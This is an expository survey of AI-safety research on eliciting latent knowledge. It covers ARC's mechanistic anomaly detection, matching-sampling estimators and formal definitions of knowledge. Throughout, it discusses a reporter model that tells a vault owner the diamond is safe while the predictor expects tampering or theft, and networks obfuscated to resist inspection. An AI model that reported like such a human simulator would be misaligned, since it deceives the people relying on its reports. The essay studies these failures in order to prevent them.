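The alignment researcher Leo Gao identified an obstacle that would remain even with unlimited computation. In Rubi Hudson's account of the argument, training first eliminates every reporter that gives a wrong answer on the labelled data, then chooses among the rest using a fixed preference, such as one for short or fast reporters. Gao argues that if this preference ignores the predictor, it can't reliably pick out the direct translator.

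Take two predictors that make identical forecasts and keep two numbers in memory:

| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor A | Is the diamond there? | Would a person think so? |
| Predictor B | Would a person think so? | Is the diamond there? |

A reporter that outputs the first number is a direct translator for A and a human simulator for B. The two numbers match on every case that people can label, so the labels can't rule out either this reporter or one that outputs the second number. The two reporters are also equally long and equally fast. Selecting reporters by a preference that ignores the predictor will therefore give the same reporter for A and B, which will be wrong for one of them.

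The argument depends on the labels coming from people who can't tell the relevant cases apart, which is less likely if an operator plans the tampering and then labels it. It also depends on there being no single reporter that translates for both predictors. A longer reporter could work out from the predictor which number is which, but a method that prefers short reporters would rule it out. One commenter objected that a translator for one predictor, attached to another, would probably output nonsense instead of simulating a person, and so would fail on the labelled cases. That seems right for two networks trained separately, but a method that is supposed to work for every possible predictor fails if even one pair like A and B exists.

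Hudson concludes that the argument rules out most of the proposals in the ELK report and the contest, including penalties that depend only on the reporter's structure. It doesn't rule out penalizing reporters for reading variables that the predictor computes late, or Hubinger and Woolverton's proposal to credit reporters for depending on the predictor's details, because both take the predictor into account.

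### Searching a finished network

Researchers in *interpretability*, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs, often search a network's internals for a *circuit*, here meaning a small part of the network that produces some behavior on its own. More precisely, given a network whose units are either on or off, one input and a number *k*, the problem is to decide whether some set of at most *k* units gives the same output when we switch all the others off.

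This question is NP-complete. It is in NP because we can check a proposed set by running the network once. It is NP-hard because we can turn a standard NP-hard problem into it: choosing the fewest cameras that cover every room in a building. We build a network with one unit for each camera, one for each room, and an output unit. The camera units are all on, a room unit is on if at least one camera covering that room is on, and the output unit is on if all the room units are. Any circuit that keeps the output on must contain the output unit, every room unit and enough camera units to cover every room. A fast method for finding the smallest circuit would therefore solve the camera problem.

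If the circuit has to match the network on every input, even checking a proposed circuit is hard. Suppose the network computes a logical formula and the proposed circuit is empty, so it always outputs "off". The two match on every input if and only if the formula has no solution. This makes the check *coNP-complete*, meaning it is as hard as proving that a formula has no solution.

The search becomes feasible if we accept any circuit from which no single unit can be removed without changing the output. We can switch units off one at a time, restore any whose removal changes the output, and repeat until no more can be removed. For 1,000 units this takes at most about a million runs, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets. The result may be far from the smallest circuit. Suppose one wide-angle camera covers 20 rooms that also have a camera each. If we remove the wide-angle camera first, we have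 to keep the other 20, even though the wide-angle camera alone would cover every room.

Another kind of explanation refers only to the inputs and identifies values that determine the output, whatever the other inputs are. Checking such an explanation is easy for a *decision tree*, which applies one yes-or-no test after another until it reaches an answer, because we can look at every endpoint compatible with those values. For neural networks, the check is coNP-complete, again because the network could compute a formula.

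The difficulty also depends on which other inputs we allow. An explanation for a vault shouldn't depend on combinations of sensor readings that never occur, so we might consider only inputs that a second program, the detector, accepts as realistic. This can make even a trivial model hard to explain. Suppose a model simply outputs its last input, *z*, and the detector accepts an input if *z* is 0 or if the remaining inputs satisfy a formula. The output is then 0 for every realistic input if and only if the formula has no solution, so checking this is coNP-complete. Without the detector, the answer would be obvious. If the model and the detector are both decision trees with 1,000 endpoints each, we can check by comparing a million pairs of endpoints.

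Like Cooper's theorem, these results are about the worst case, and a trained network may be much easier to explain. Cryptography gives a stronger reason for pessimism about some networks. In a 2026 overview of research at ARC, Mike Winer notes that most cryptographers believe that *indistinguishability obfuscation* is possible. This is a way of rewriting programs so that, if two programs of the same size compute the same function, nobody can efficiently tell which of them a rewritten version came from. If somebody rewrote predictors A and B in this way, no feasible inspection could recover a difference between them that doesn't affect their forecasts.

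Ordinary training has no obvious reason to produce such code, but ARC wants methods that would work even against a network designed to resist them. It proposes watching the training and recording each new piece of structure as it enters the weights. In the scrambled-fact example, this would be like seeing the key before somebody hides it. The hardness results above don't directly apply to an observer with such a record, because they assume access to only the finished network.

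### Explaining a forecast instead of translating it

ARC describes its later approach to ELK as searching for the "reason" for particular correlations in a model's output. The approach does not begin by training a reporter on labelled answers. Developers would collect cases in which they are confident that the diamond is safe and find an explanation of why the forecasts show a diamond. For a new plan, they would check whether the same explanation accounts for the diamond on the screen. If the diamond appears for another reason, such as a picture in front of the lens, the system raises an alarm. This method, which ARC calls *mechanistic anomaly detection*, doesn't need a translation of the predictor's concepts, but an alarm shows only that something unusual is producing the forecast.

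In ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022), Christiano divided the plan into three steps: define what counts as an explanation, find explanations for a model's important behaviors, and check whether a particular forecast happens because of a given explanation. He had some intuition for why the first and third steps should be possible but no simple story for the second, so he named it the natural candidate for the main technical risk.

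Christiano argued that finding explanations might be tractable. Given a formal definition of an explanation, a computer could score candidates and search for a good one. If an explanation never needs more parameters than the model, a random search for the explanation would take no longer than a random search for the model. If training instead improves the model through a series of small changes, each matching change to the explanation would have to be no larger than the change to the model. Christiano thinks that if this works for such a local search, it very plausibly works for gradient descent, the usual way of training networks. Developers could then build the explanation alongside the model.

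Some explanations are larger. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die according to fixed rules that take perhaps 200 bits to write down. Some patterns appear together more often than they would by chance because of *gliders*, small groups of cells that travel across the grid. The explanation for another correlation might involve a particular pattern of 250 cells, which takes more bits to describe than the rules do.

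Christiano responds that a pattern can cause a noticeable correlation only if it occurs often enough. A particular glider occupies a block of three by three cells, so a random block matches it with probability 1/512, and a search through random blocks would soon find one. A particular pattern of 250 cells arises by chance about once in 10⁷⁵ tries. Finding it by random search would be nearly impossible, but it would also almost never occur in a grid of any realistic size, so it would almost never cause anything. Searching for the cause should therefore take no more computation than the model uses to produce the effect.

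From this he conjectured that finding an explanation never takes much more computation than finding and running the model. He had no proof and knew of no clear counterexample. The glider argument works because gliders arise at random, but training selects structure over many steps, so the search would have to follow those steps.

He also pointed out that ELK already relies on a similar assumption. Unless there is an efficient way to tell actions that protect the diamond from actions that tamper with the camera, even perfect labels for every case wouldn't let developers train an honest reporter. Christiano considered this question more basic and planned to work on it first. One of his test cases is Fermat's primality test, which a predictor could use to forecast the color of the vault's lamp. Primes pass it because they are prime, but the composite number 341 passes too. One more check separates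 the two causes:

$$2^{85} \equiv 32, \qquad 2^{170} \equiv 32^2 \equiv 1 \pmod{341}$$

If a number *n* is prime, 1 and *n* − 1 are the only remainders that give 1 when squared and divided by *n*. For 341, the remainder 32 also gives 1, so 341 can't be prime. Checking this takes almost no extra work, since the test already needs 2³⁴⁰, which one can calculate by squaring 2⁸⁵ twice, and 2⁸⁵ leaves remainder 32. Mathematicians found this check because they understand primes. Christiano wanted to know whether an algorithm could turn the weaker test into the better one.

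### Competing with random samples

None of this gave researchers a way to measure how good an explanation was. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes judging an explanation of a network by whether it helps an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs would, using the same amount of computation.

The intended use is estimating the probability of rare disasters. Suppose a second program labels a model's output catastrophic exactly when three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. A catastrophe then has probability 10⁻¹⁸, so seeing one would take about 10¹⁸ random samples. Anyone who understood this structure could estimate the three probabilities separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply them.

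ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that this kind of estimate is always possible. For every network design there should be an estimator *G* that receives the network's parameters θ, an explanation no longer than θ up to a constant factor, and a tolerance ε. It may use about as much computation as 1/ε² runs of the network, and its error has to satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x\, M_\theta(c,x)\big]$$

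The right-hand side is the error expected from 1/ε² random samples. The network *M* has two inputs because otherwise the "explanation" could contain the answer. With two inputs, the explanation has to be fixed first, and the estimator must then give the average over *x* for a randomly chosen *c*.

The estimator must also be *mechanistic*, a term that ARC has not defined formally. Roughly, it must not assume that inputs it hasn't examined behave like those it has. Suppose it starts with an estimate of 0 for the network's average output, then runs the network on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Without a structural reason to expect the same elsewhere, its new estimate is 100/2ⁿ, whereas ordinary sampling would give 1. This rule is meant to protect against a model that behaves well on every input anyone tries but badly on others.

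The principle by itself implies only that a suitable explanation exists. A stronger version is that for any training procedure, there should be a second procedure that finds the explanation by monitoring the training and takes at most a constant factor longer. If the two took equally long, developers would pay twice as much as for training alone. This stronger version is Christiano's 2022 conjecture in a form that researchers can test on one kind of network at a time.

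The principle is compatible with the #P-hardness of exact inference because it requires only the accuracy that sampling provides. ARC reports that it can match sampling without drawing random samples when estimating what fraction of assignments satisfies a random logical formula. In Cooper's construction, that fraction is the probability of Y.

### The result for random networks

The most developed result is for *multilayer perceptrons*, networks that alternate between multiplying by a table of weights and applying a simple function to each unit. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a randomly weighted network's average output over inputs drawn from a *Gaussian*, or bell-curve, distribution.

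For a single unit, a formula can replace sampling. A common type of unit leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. If its input has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 random samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

Later layers are harder because the units' outputs are no longer Gaussian and depend on one another. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate *cumulants* for each layer from those of the layer before. First-order cumulants are the averages, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants describe more complicated dependence and are zero for a Gaussian distribution. In a wide random network, each unit adds up many weakly related inputs, so the distribution stays nearly Gaussian and the algorithm can ignore all but the first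 few orders.

The error here is the squared difference between the estimate and the true average, averaged over random draws of the weights. For a network with *n* units per layer and a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time of order *n*²/ε² to bring this error down to ε². The best of the new algorithms takes time of order *n*/ε² if ε² is at most of order 1/*n*², which makes it faster by a factor of order *n*. The proof covers units that apply polynomials, but the experiments used the more common type of unit described above.

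With 256 units per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for two hidden layers and between 10 and 100 for four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. The method is especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30 percent. For events this rare, sampling with the same amount of computation is less accurate than always guessing zero.

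A developer, however, has one network rather than a random draw. If the algorithm were off by 1 for one network in a million and perfect for the rest, its average squared error would be 10⁻⁶. That is below 1/256², so the algorithm would still count as very accurate. Training might produce the kind of network that is rare among random ones. Someone could also choose the weights so that the network computes one of Cooper's formulas, and the guarantee would not cover that network.

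In one experiment, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with samples. They suggest this may be because the guarantees hold only for random networks. They expect that estimates for trained networks will require a record of the training.

### What an explanation has to cover

Winer's overview describes the full plan as it stood in 2026. Developers would monitor training for new structure and turn that structure into advice for an estimator. They would then use the estimator to calculate the probability of a catastrophe and train the model to lower that probability. ARC has made most of its progress on estimators that need no advice. Winer writes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of identifying structure, and that continued failure to find good examples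 would be a huge red flag. ARC has mostly deprioritized mechanistic anomaly detection, the part of the plan closest to ELK, and nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, thinks the ambitious plan has about zero chance of working. He reports that his colleagues usually gave it 10 to 20 percent. Among other things, he doubts ARC's belief that every surprising mathematical pattern has a reasonably short explanation. The Hadamard conjecture, for example, states that for every size divisible by four, there is a square table of plus and minus ones in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Most mathematicians expect it to be true, but ARC's researchers couldn't find a simple reason for it.

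Christiano's biggest worry is about facts that a model picks up from its data. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text does, and nothing inside the model explains this further. But if developers may also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as a fact that needs no further explanation, the explanation is useless for safety. Demanding deeper explanations is risky too. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A search rewarded for finding the connection might use all its compute rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the model that matters. This would violate Christiano's bound, because the search would be looking for something the model never computed.

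Another problem is that an explanation can refer to a goal without saying how it is achieved. We expect food on a shop's shelves because competent people work there, even if we don't know how it is delivered. Similarly, one could explain why the SmartVault's camera shows a diamond by saying that the system aims to show one and is competent. This explanation holds whether the system guards the diamond or fakes the picture. Matolcsi never saw a clear rule for how much of an explanation may rely on goals and competence.

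In the discussion of these objections, one ARC researcher conceded that no realistic application to alignment could avoid the problem of facts learned from data. In 2026 another said that ARC no longer plans to treat any purely computational fact as brute. If a chess program is 96.2 percent less likely to win after losing its queen, the estimator should be able to predict this from the program itself, more accurately than if the same computation were spent playing games. The explanation would describe everything training has built into the network and could be about as large as the network. The estimator would work out unimportant details when a question required them, so nothing would have to be singled out in advance as worth explaining.

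The same researcher proposes learning the simplest facts about the outside world from data and deriving the model's behavior from them. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple enough to accept, but "this model always behaves well" is too complex, because stating it fully takes about as much information as describing the model itself.

This reply removes some of the vagueness that Matolcsi objected to, but it makes explanations harder to find, as the researcher acknowledges. It also still needs to be demonstrated on trained networks. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress, but not a complete solution, for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the final weights. Wu and colleagues list fully trained perceptrons among their open problems.

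## Whether content that is costly to extract counts as knowledge

People can agree on every step a predictor computes and still disagree about what it knows if they define knowledge differently. The definition matters for ELK because Christiano and colleagues count a reporter's answer as a failure only if the model knows a better one. If a model counts as knowing everything that follows from its world model, no feasible reporter could always succeed. A narrower definition makes success easier but may leave out facts the vault's owner needs.

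Four facts show how the definitions differ:

1. The vault has two doors. The predictor stores this fact and uses it in every forecast.
2. 26 × 37 = 962. The predictor has a routine for multiplication but has never run it on these numbers.
3. RSA-2048 has two particular prime factors. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that the company RSA Laboratories published as a challenge, and nobody has publicly factored it. It is printed on a poster in the vault, so the predictor has all its digits.
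4. A thief has taken the diamond behind a screen that blocks the camera for good. The theft never affects any footage that the predictor has to forecast.

### Knowing everything that follows

The standard logic of knowledge goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). An agent considers a set of worlds possible, and it knows a statement if the statement is true in all of them. Before the predictor has seen any footage, its set includes worlds with a theft and worlds without one, so it doesn't know whether one will happen.

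Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, spell out what this definition implies. If *Kφ* means that the agent knows φ, then

$$(K\varphi \wedge K(\varphi \Rightarrow \psi)) \Rightarrow K\psi$$

In words, an agent that knows φ, and knows that φ implies ψ, also knows ψ. This is because ψ is true in every world where both φ and "φ implies ψ" are true. The agent also knows every logical truth, since logical truths hold in all worlds. Logicians call this property *logical omniscience*.

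By this definition, the predictor knows that 26 × 37 is 962 and knows the factors of RSA-2048. A thermostat would know these facts too, because arithmetic is the same in every possible world. Whether the predictor knows about the theft behind the screen depends on the earlier footage. If that footage rules out every world without a theft, the predictor knows about the theft, even if inferring it would take longer than the age of the universe.

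The definition is still useful for some purposes. *What Can Machines Know?* (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, 1986) calls it an external, information-based notion of knowledge. *Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern, Moses and Vardi, 1994) explains that a system's designer ascribes this knowledge to it, and that nobody assumes the system computes what it knows. The definition suits an engineer who asks whether a set of sensors could ever reveal a theft, because no amount of computation will help if the readings are the same with and without one. But it ignores how long the computation takes, which matters to an owner who needs an answer in time to catch the thief.

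*Resource-bounded inference with three-valued neighborhood semantics* (Klassen 2015) quotes a 1991 passage in which the philosopher Robert Stalnaker argues that computation makes no sense as an activity of an omniscient agent. Such an agent already knows all the consequences of its information, so it has nothing to gain by working them out. A predictor spends nearly all its computation working out consequences, so a definition of knowledge that ignores this work leaves out most of what the predictor does.

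Stalnaker also saw a difficulty with the obvious fix, which is to count only what the agent can easily access as knowledge. Scott Aaronson (2011) explains it in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, using Stalnaker's example. Most people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, for instance by computing 40² − 3², but far fewer could quickly name the prime factors of 1591. The same fact answers both questions, so it is unclear whether someone who can access it through only one of them knows it.

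A reporter could be in the same position. It could answer almost instantly whether two given primes multiply to RSA-2048, but nobody can ask it about the right primes without first finding them.

### Explicit and implicit belief

Hintikka mentioned, but didn't favor, a reading of his logic in which the operator *K* stands for what follows from an agent's knowledge instead of for the knowledge itself. *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (Levesque, 1984) adopted this reading. An agent's *explicit* beliefs are the ones it actually holds, and its *implicit* beliefs include everything that follows from them. The predictor explicitly believes that the vault has two doors, but its belief about the factors of RSA-2048 is at most implicit. The language models in the two-hop experiments likewise held two facts explicitly but only implicitly held the conclusion that follows from them.

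Levesque gave explicit beliefs a weaker logic instead of simply listing them. Suppose the predictor explicitly believes "there was a theft" and "either there was no theft or the alarm rang". In ordinary logic, it follows that the alarm rang. Levesque's logic also allows a situation in which "there was a theft" is both true and false. Both beliefs hold in that situation even if the alarm did not ring, so the conclusion doesn't follow, and the predictor need not explicitly believe it.

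The agent still believes everything that follows from its beliefs in the weaker logic. Klassen cites a 1986 objection by Moshe Vardi that real agents can't reason perfectly in this logic any more than in the ordinary one. Levesque himself later criticised the approach because it rules out very easy inferences, such as the one about the alarm, and can require too much reasoning in a version that can express "all" and "some".

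Klassen therefore follows later work that replaces the single class of explicit beliefs with an endless series of levels. Each level contains the statements the agent can conclude with at most a given amount of effort. The product 26 × 37 would be on a low level, and the factors of RSA-2048 would be on one that no agent will reach by known methods.

Storing a statement isn't enough for explicit belief, either. A predictor that forecasts a thief's movements may store what the thief thinks is happening, including the thief's mistakes. A reporter that treated this record as the predictor's own beliefs would pass those mistakes on to the owner.

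### Knowledge as an algorithm's answers

Halpern, Moses and Vardi proposed defining knowledge by what an agent can compute. In Halpern and Pucella's version, the agent has a *knowledge algorithm*, which takes a statement and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent knows the statement if the algorithm returns "Yes". An algorithm limited to a few seconds could return "Yes" for the two doors and for 26 × 37 = 962, but it would return "?" for a statement about the factors' last digits.

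A reporter is much like a knowledge algorithm for the predictor. Halpern and Pucella call an algorithm *sound* if, among other things, it returns "Yes" only for statements that are true in every world the agent considers possible. The direct translator is sound in this sense, but the human simulator isn't, because it can report that the diamond is safe when the diamond has been stolen in every world the predictor considers possible. If soundness weren't required, attaching a human simulator would be enough to make the predictor "know" that a stolen diamond is in the vault.

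The definition assumes that the agent comes with an algorithm for answering questions, but the SmartVault's predictor only forecasts footage. In *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis*, Halpern and Pucella mention an earlier definition by Yoram Moses (1988) that avoids this assumption. Moses asked whether *any* algorithm in a certain class, such as polynomial-time algorithms, could compute the knowledge. His definition suits ELK better because developers are looking for a reporter that doesn't exist yet.

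Algorithmic knowledge also puts almost no constraints on which statements an agent can know together. Halpern and Pucella describe a theorem that, for any finite list of statements, there is an algorithm that makes an agent know exactly the statements on the list. The agent could know that the diamond was stolen and know that the thief left through the back door, but not know the single statement that both happened. *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* restores some structure by requiring the algorithm to use fixed rules of deduction, which one can choose so that the algorithm always finishes in polynomial time.

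### Knowing how to answer a family of questions

Aaronson argues that computational difficulty is already part of what people mean by knowledge. His example is the largest known prime, which in 2011 was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. No mathematician would call "the first prime larger than 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1" a known prime, even though the phrase describes exactly one number and a simple program is certain to find it eventually. Aaronson's explanation is that we have a fast algorithm for writing out the digits of the first number but none that is provably fast for the second.

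The factors of RSA-2048 are like the second number. The phrase "the two primes whose product is the number on the poster" describes them exactly, but nobody knows a fast way to write them out.

Aaronson suggests that knowing *how* is more basic than knowing *that*. To know Spanish, or the rules of bridge, is to have a method for answering many questions in a reasonable time. On this view, a person can know that 43 × 37 = 1591 but not know the factors of 1591, without contradiction, because they know a fast way to multiply but no fast way to factor.

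This view also avoids the omniscience that came from closure under logic. Suppose an agent knows how to add and multiply, and knows how to do anything it can build by combining methods it has, with a limit on how often it may repeat a step. A theorem based on work by Alan Cobham in 1965 shows that, with suitable starting operations, the agent can compute exactly the functions that are computable in polynomial time. If factoring isn't one of them, the agent doesn't know how to factor, however many methods it combines.

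Aaronson discusses three objections. One is that an agent can run a fast algorithm without having discovered it, so we still need an account of how agents know algorithms. Another is that a single question belongs to many families of questions. "Is 432,150 composite?" is hard for people if they treat it as a question about large numbers in general, but trivial once they notice that the number ends in 0. Whether they know the answer therefore depends on which family they recognise the question as belonging to.

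The third objection is that polynomial time only constrains families of problems whose size grows without limit. Computing perfect play on an ordinary chessboard would take perhaps 10⁶⁰ steps, but that is a constant, so the theory can't explain why somebody who knows the rules doesn't know the best move. RSA-2048 is also a single number, so a short program with its factors built in could print them immediately. Aaronson replies that growth rates usually predict what happens at practical sizes, so we can rely on them until we find a case where they don't. He doesn't claim to have solved the problem of logical omniscience and says he has no idea whether a satisfying account is possible.

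### Program length and running time

Abram Demski's *L-knowledge* quantifies how hard it is to answer a single question about a predictor. Demski starts from the intuition that someone with a book explaining a very fast sorting method has a practical kind of knowledge, because they can look the method up when they need it, while someone with an encrypted copy and no key does not.

More precisely, a program reads a record of everything the predictor computed in some situation. The program outputs one bit for whether it can answer the question there and, if it can, another bit for the answer. If the program is *K* bits long and takes *T* steps, the predictor has L-knowledge of the answer when

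$$K + \log_2 T < L$$

A program with a length of 6 that runs for 8 steps has a cost of

$$6 + \log_2 8 = 6 + 3 = 9$$

so the predictor has L-knowledge of the answer for every *L* above 9. Another program may be shorter or faster, which makes 9 an upper limit on the true cost.

The logarithm makes sense if we imagine searching for the program by brute force. There are 2⁶ = 64 programs of length 6, and running each for 8 steps takes 512 = 2⁹ steps. The cost is the logarithm of the number of steps needed to run every program of that length for that long.

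The program has to be right whenever its first bit indicates that it can answer. Without this condition, every yes-or-no fact would be easy to extract, since one of the two programs "always output yes" and "always output no" gives the right answer. Demski notes that a program can still get around the condition by recognising one situation and answering only in that one. The only added difficulty is recognising that situation. The condition is also too strict, because it excludes a program that is right 95 percent of the time. Demski left a version with probabilities for later.

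The program can read the predictor's record, so it only has to do the work that the predictor hasn't done. It can look up the number of doors. To find 26 × 37, it can call the multiplication routine, or use a few more lines of code if it has to supply its own. If the predictor has kept track of the diamond behind the screen, finding its location may be as easy as looking up the number of doors. If the predictor stopped tracking the diamond when the screen dropped, the program has to infer its location. A fact can count as L-knowledge without improving any forecast, so L-knowledge can include the theft.

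Demski worries about leaving out something the AI knows, especially facts it uses in its plans. He isn't worried about counting too much as knowledge, because a reporter that knows more than the predictor is safe. He conjectures that if a system's plans depend on a fact, so that it would act differently if the fact were different, it has L-knowledge of that fact for some fairly low *L*. If the conjecture were true, a reporter that covered everything below this limit would reveal any theft the SmartVault had deliberately planned around. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and even a low-*L* program may be very hard to find.

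### Where to put the limit

Adding a program's length to the logarithm of its running time penalizes long searches too little. Suppose a program that tries every possible divisor is 500 bits long. It may need about 2¹⁰²⁴ divisions to factor RSA-2048, but these add only 1,024, for a total of roughly 1,524. The total for a translator with a million parameters is at least a million, even at one bit per parameter. So any limit high enough to count this translator's output as knowledge also counts the factors of RSA-2048.

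The precise formula isn't essential. Rubi Hudson, who develops L-knowledge further, points out that any measure that increases with both length and time would have similar properties. One could avoid the problem by setting separate limits on length and time, so that a small saving in length can't offset an astronomical running time. The time limit could be the time one forecast takes, in keeping with the limit that Christiano and colleagues set for a reporter.

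But a limit based on how much computation the forecast takes makes knowledge depend on how wasteful the predictor is. If two predictors store the same facts and make the same forecasts, but one takes a thousand times as many steps, the slow one is allowed a thousand times as much computation for each answer, so it "knows" things that the fast one doesn't. A fixed limit in seconds is no better, because the predictor would gain knowledge whenever its owner bought a faster computer.

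Hudson distinguishes answers a person can retrieve at once, answers that take some thought, and answers the person could only describe how to find. Of the examples here, 26 × 37 falls into the second group and the factors of RSA-2048 into the third. But the answer to a multiplication moves from one group to the next as the numbers get longer, and no particular number of digits marks the change.

The order in which people notice things doesn't provide a boundary either. Aaronson observes that a person may have learned that 91 is composite and still need a moment to recall it. The same person has probably never thought about 83,190 but can see at once that it is composite.

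For the owner, stating how much effort it takes to extract the content may be more useful than deciding where knowledge begins. Klassen discusses a well-known argument by the computer scientist Robert Moore: if I had an older brother, I would know, and I don't know of one, so I don't have one. Klassen suggests that "I would know" means "it would be obvious to me". The argument works only because it would take so little effort to notice an older brother.

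If a reporter reports that the predictor knows of no theft, the owner can conclude that there was none only if the reporter's computation would have revealed one. The computation needed for one forecast might well reveal a clumsy burglary, but it would not reveal a theft ordered in an encrypted message. "No theft found within the time of one forecast" therefore gives the owner a better idea of what the reporter could have missed than "the predictor does not know of a theft".

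### Facts that improve the forecast

ARC's informal criteria take a different approach. They look mainly at what the model uses, and only indirectly at what an answer would cost. Suppose that a reporter says the diamond is safe although a thief has taken it. According to Christiano and colleagues, the following features together would strongly suggest that the model knew better:

- The question is unambiguously about something in the world, in this case the theft.
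- The two possible answers are very different.
- The theft has observable effects, and people roughly understand them.
- The model understands how people use the relevant words, and would answer correctly in cases where people can tell what happened, if it had an incentive to.
- The theft matters for the model's loss, because the best forecast depends on whether it happened.
- Some feature of the model's computation is robustly correlated with thefts, and this correlation lowers the loss.
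- On this particular input, the same feature gives the forecast a much lower loss than it would have if there had been no theft.

The sixth feature is the central one, and an experimenter could test for it in a simple case. Imagine that half of all videos include a theft, and that an alarm light comes on the next morning exactly when there was one. The predictor keeps a number in memory that correctly indicates a theft 90 percent of the time, and it forecasts the light with 90 percent confidence on that basis. Its average loss is

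$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

compared with 1 bit for a predictor that can only guess. Now the experimenter overwrites the number with a coin flip. The predictor is still 90 percent confident but right only half the time, so its loss rises to about 1.74 bits. The correlation with thefts was therefore helping the forecast. If overwriting the number had changed nothing, the predictor would have stored the fact without using it, and this feature would be absent.

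The number of doors meets the sixth criterion, because it affects every forecast. The product 26 × 37 doesn't meet it, unless the predictor has to forecast something that depends on the product, such as the total on a bill. The factors of RSA-2048 don't meet it, because nothing in the predictor's computation is correlated with them, and even predicting whether the lamp is red or green doesn't require them.

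The theft behind the screen is the difficult case. As described, it makes no difference to any forecast, so it does not meet the fifth and seventh criteria. Hudson raised this case against Christiano's bound on the reporter's complexity. Hudson also thinks that a definition based on use may count too much as knowledge in other cases, since a predictor can lower its loss with heuristics and assumptions that nobody would call knowledge.

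The objection about the screen is stronger against that bound than against the ELK report. The report offers its criteria as evidence and explicitly doesn't require all of them, so a model that fails to meet them might still know about the theft. But the bound depends on Christiano's stricter rule that only facts the predictor uses to improve its forecasts count as known, and that rule excludes the theft.

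One could weaken the requirement by dropping the condition about the particular input. Suppose the predictor tracks the diamond with the same internal feature whether or not a screen is in the way, and this feature lowered its loss in many videos where the diamond was visible later. It would be natural to say the predictor knows where the diamond is in this video too, although the knowledge doesn't help here. If training has instead taught the predictor to stop tracking objects once they are hidden for good, it has no location to report, and the weaker requirement again gives the right result.

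Christiano replies that borderline cases can wait. He agrees that the definition is imprecise and calls this the main way in which ELK is not well defined. But every method proposed so far fails in cases where the model obviously knows the answer, so researchers can work on those first. He expects most of the ambiguity to be gone by the time a method handles all the obvious cases. Until then, the ELK report leaves the decision to human judgement.

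This is a reasonable way to reject bad methods, since one clear failure is enough. It is less helpful for deciding whether a method is good enough to protect a diamond, because a thief with a screen can choose a borderline case. Demski instead prefers to define knowledge first, hoping that a good definition will suggest a method for eliciting it.

### Secrets that a machine can be made to output

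Cryptographers needed a precise definition of knowledge for tasks such as letting a customer's device prove to a bank that it knows a secret key without revealing the key. Hintikka's definition is useless for this because the public information usually determines the key, so everyone would already count as knowing it.

Mihir Bellare and Oded Goldreich gave what became a standard definition in *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge* (1992). A machine knows a secret if an efficient procedure, called an *extractor*, can use the machine to output the secret. The extractor may run the machine any number of times, and may *rewind* it by returning it to an earlier state and continuing with a different message.

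Claus Schnorr's identification protocol, published in 1989, shows how this works. In a small example, all parties know the modulus 23 and the number 2. The powers of 2 repeat after 11 steps, because 2¹¹ = 2048 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23. The prover's secret is 7. Its public key is 13, the remainder when 2⁷ = 128 is divided by 23.

To prove that it knows the secret, the prover picks a random number called a *nonce*, say 3, and sends 2³ = 8. The verifier replies with a random challenge *c* between 0 and 10. The prover then sends the response

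$$s = 3 + 7c \pmod{11}$$

For the challenge 2, the response is 17, which becomes 6. The verifier checks it without using the secret, by comparing two remainders:

$$2^6 \equiv 18, \qquad 8 \times 13^2 \equiv 18 \pmod{23}$$

They agree, so the verifier accepts. The random nonce hides the secret, because a response of 6 to this challenge is equally likely whatever the secret is. Someone without the secret could even have made up this conversation by first choosing the challenge 2 and the response 6, then calculating that the opening message must be 8.

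The extractor can do something that the verifier can't. It saves the prover's state after the prover has sent 8, gives it the challenge 2 and records the response 6. Then it restores the saved state and gives the challenge 5. The nonce is still 3, so the response is 3 + 35 = 38, which becomes 5. The extractor now has two equations with the same unknown nonce *k* and secret *x*:

$$k + 2x \equiv 6, \qquad k + 5x \equiv 5 \pmod{11}$$

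Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 3*x* ≡ −1 ≡ 10 (mod 11). Since 3 × 4 = 12 ≡ 1, multiplying both sides by 4 gives the extractor the secret, *x* ≡ 40 ≡ 7.

With numbers this small, anyone could find 7 by trying all the exponents. In real use there are around 2²⁵⁶ exponents, and no known method can find the right one from the public key in practice. The extractor still needs only two responses, and it works however the machine stores the secret, even if the secret is scrambled or spread over many files.

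A machine that can answer only one challenge for each opening message passes with probability 1/11. Bellare and Goldreich call this the *knowledge error*, κ. If a machine passes with a higher probability *p*, the expected number of steps that the extractor takes must be at most

$$\frac{\text{a polynomial in the size of the problem}}{p - \kappa}$$

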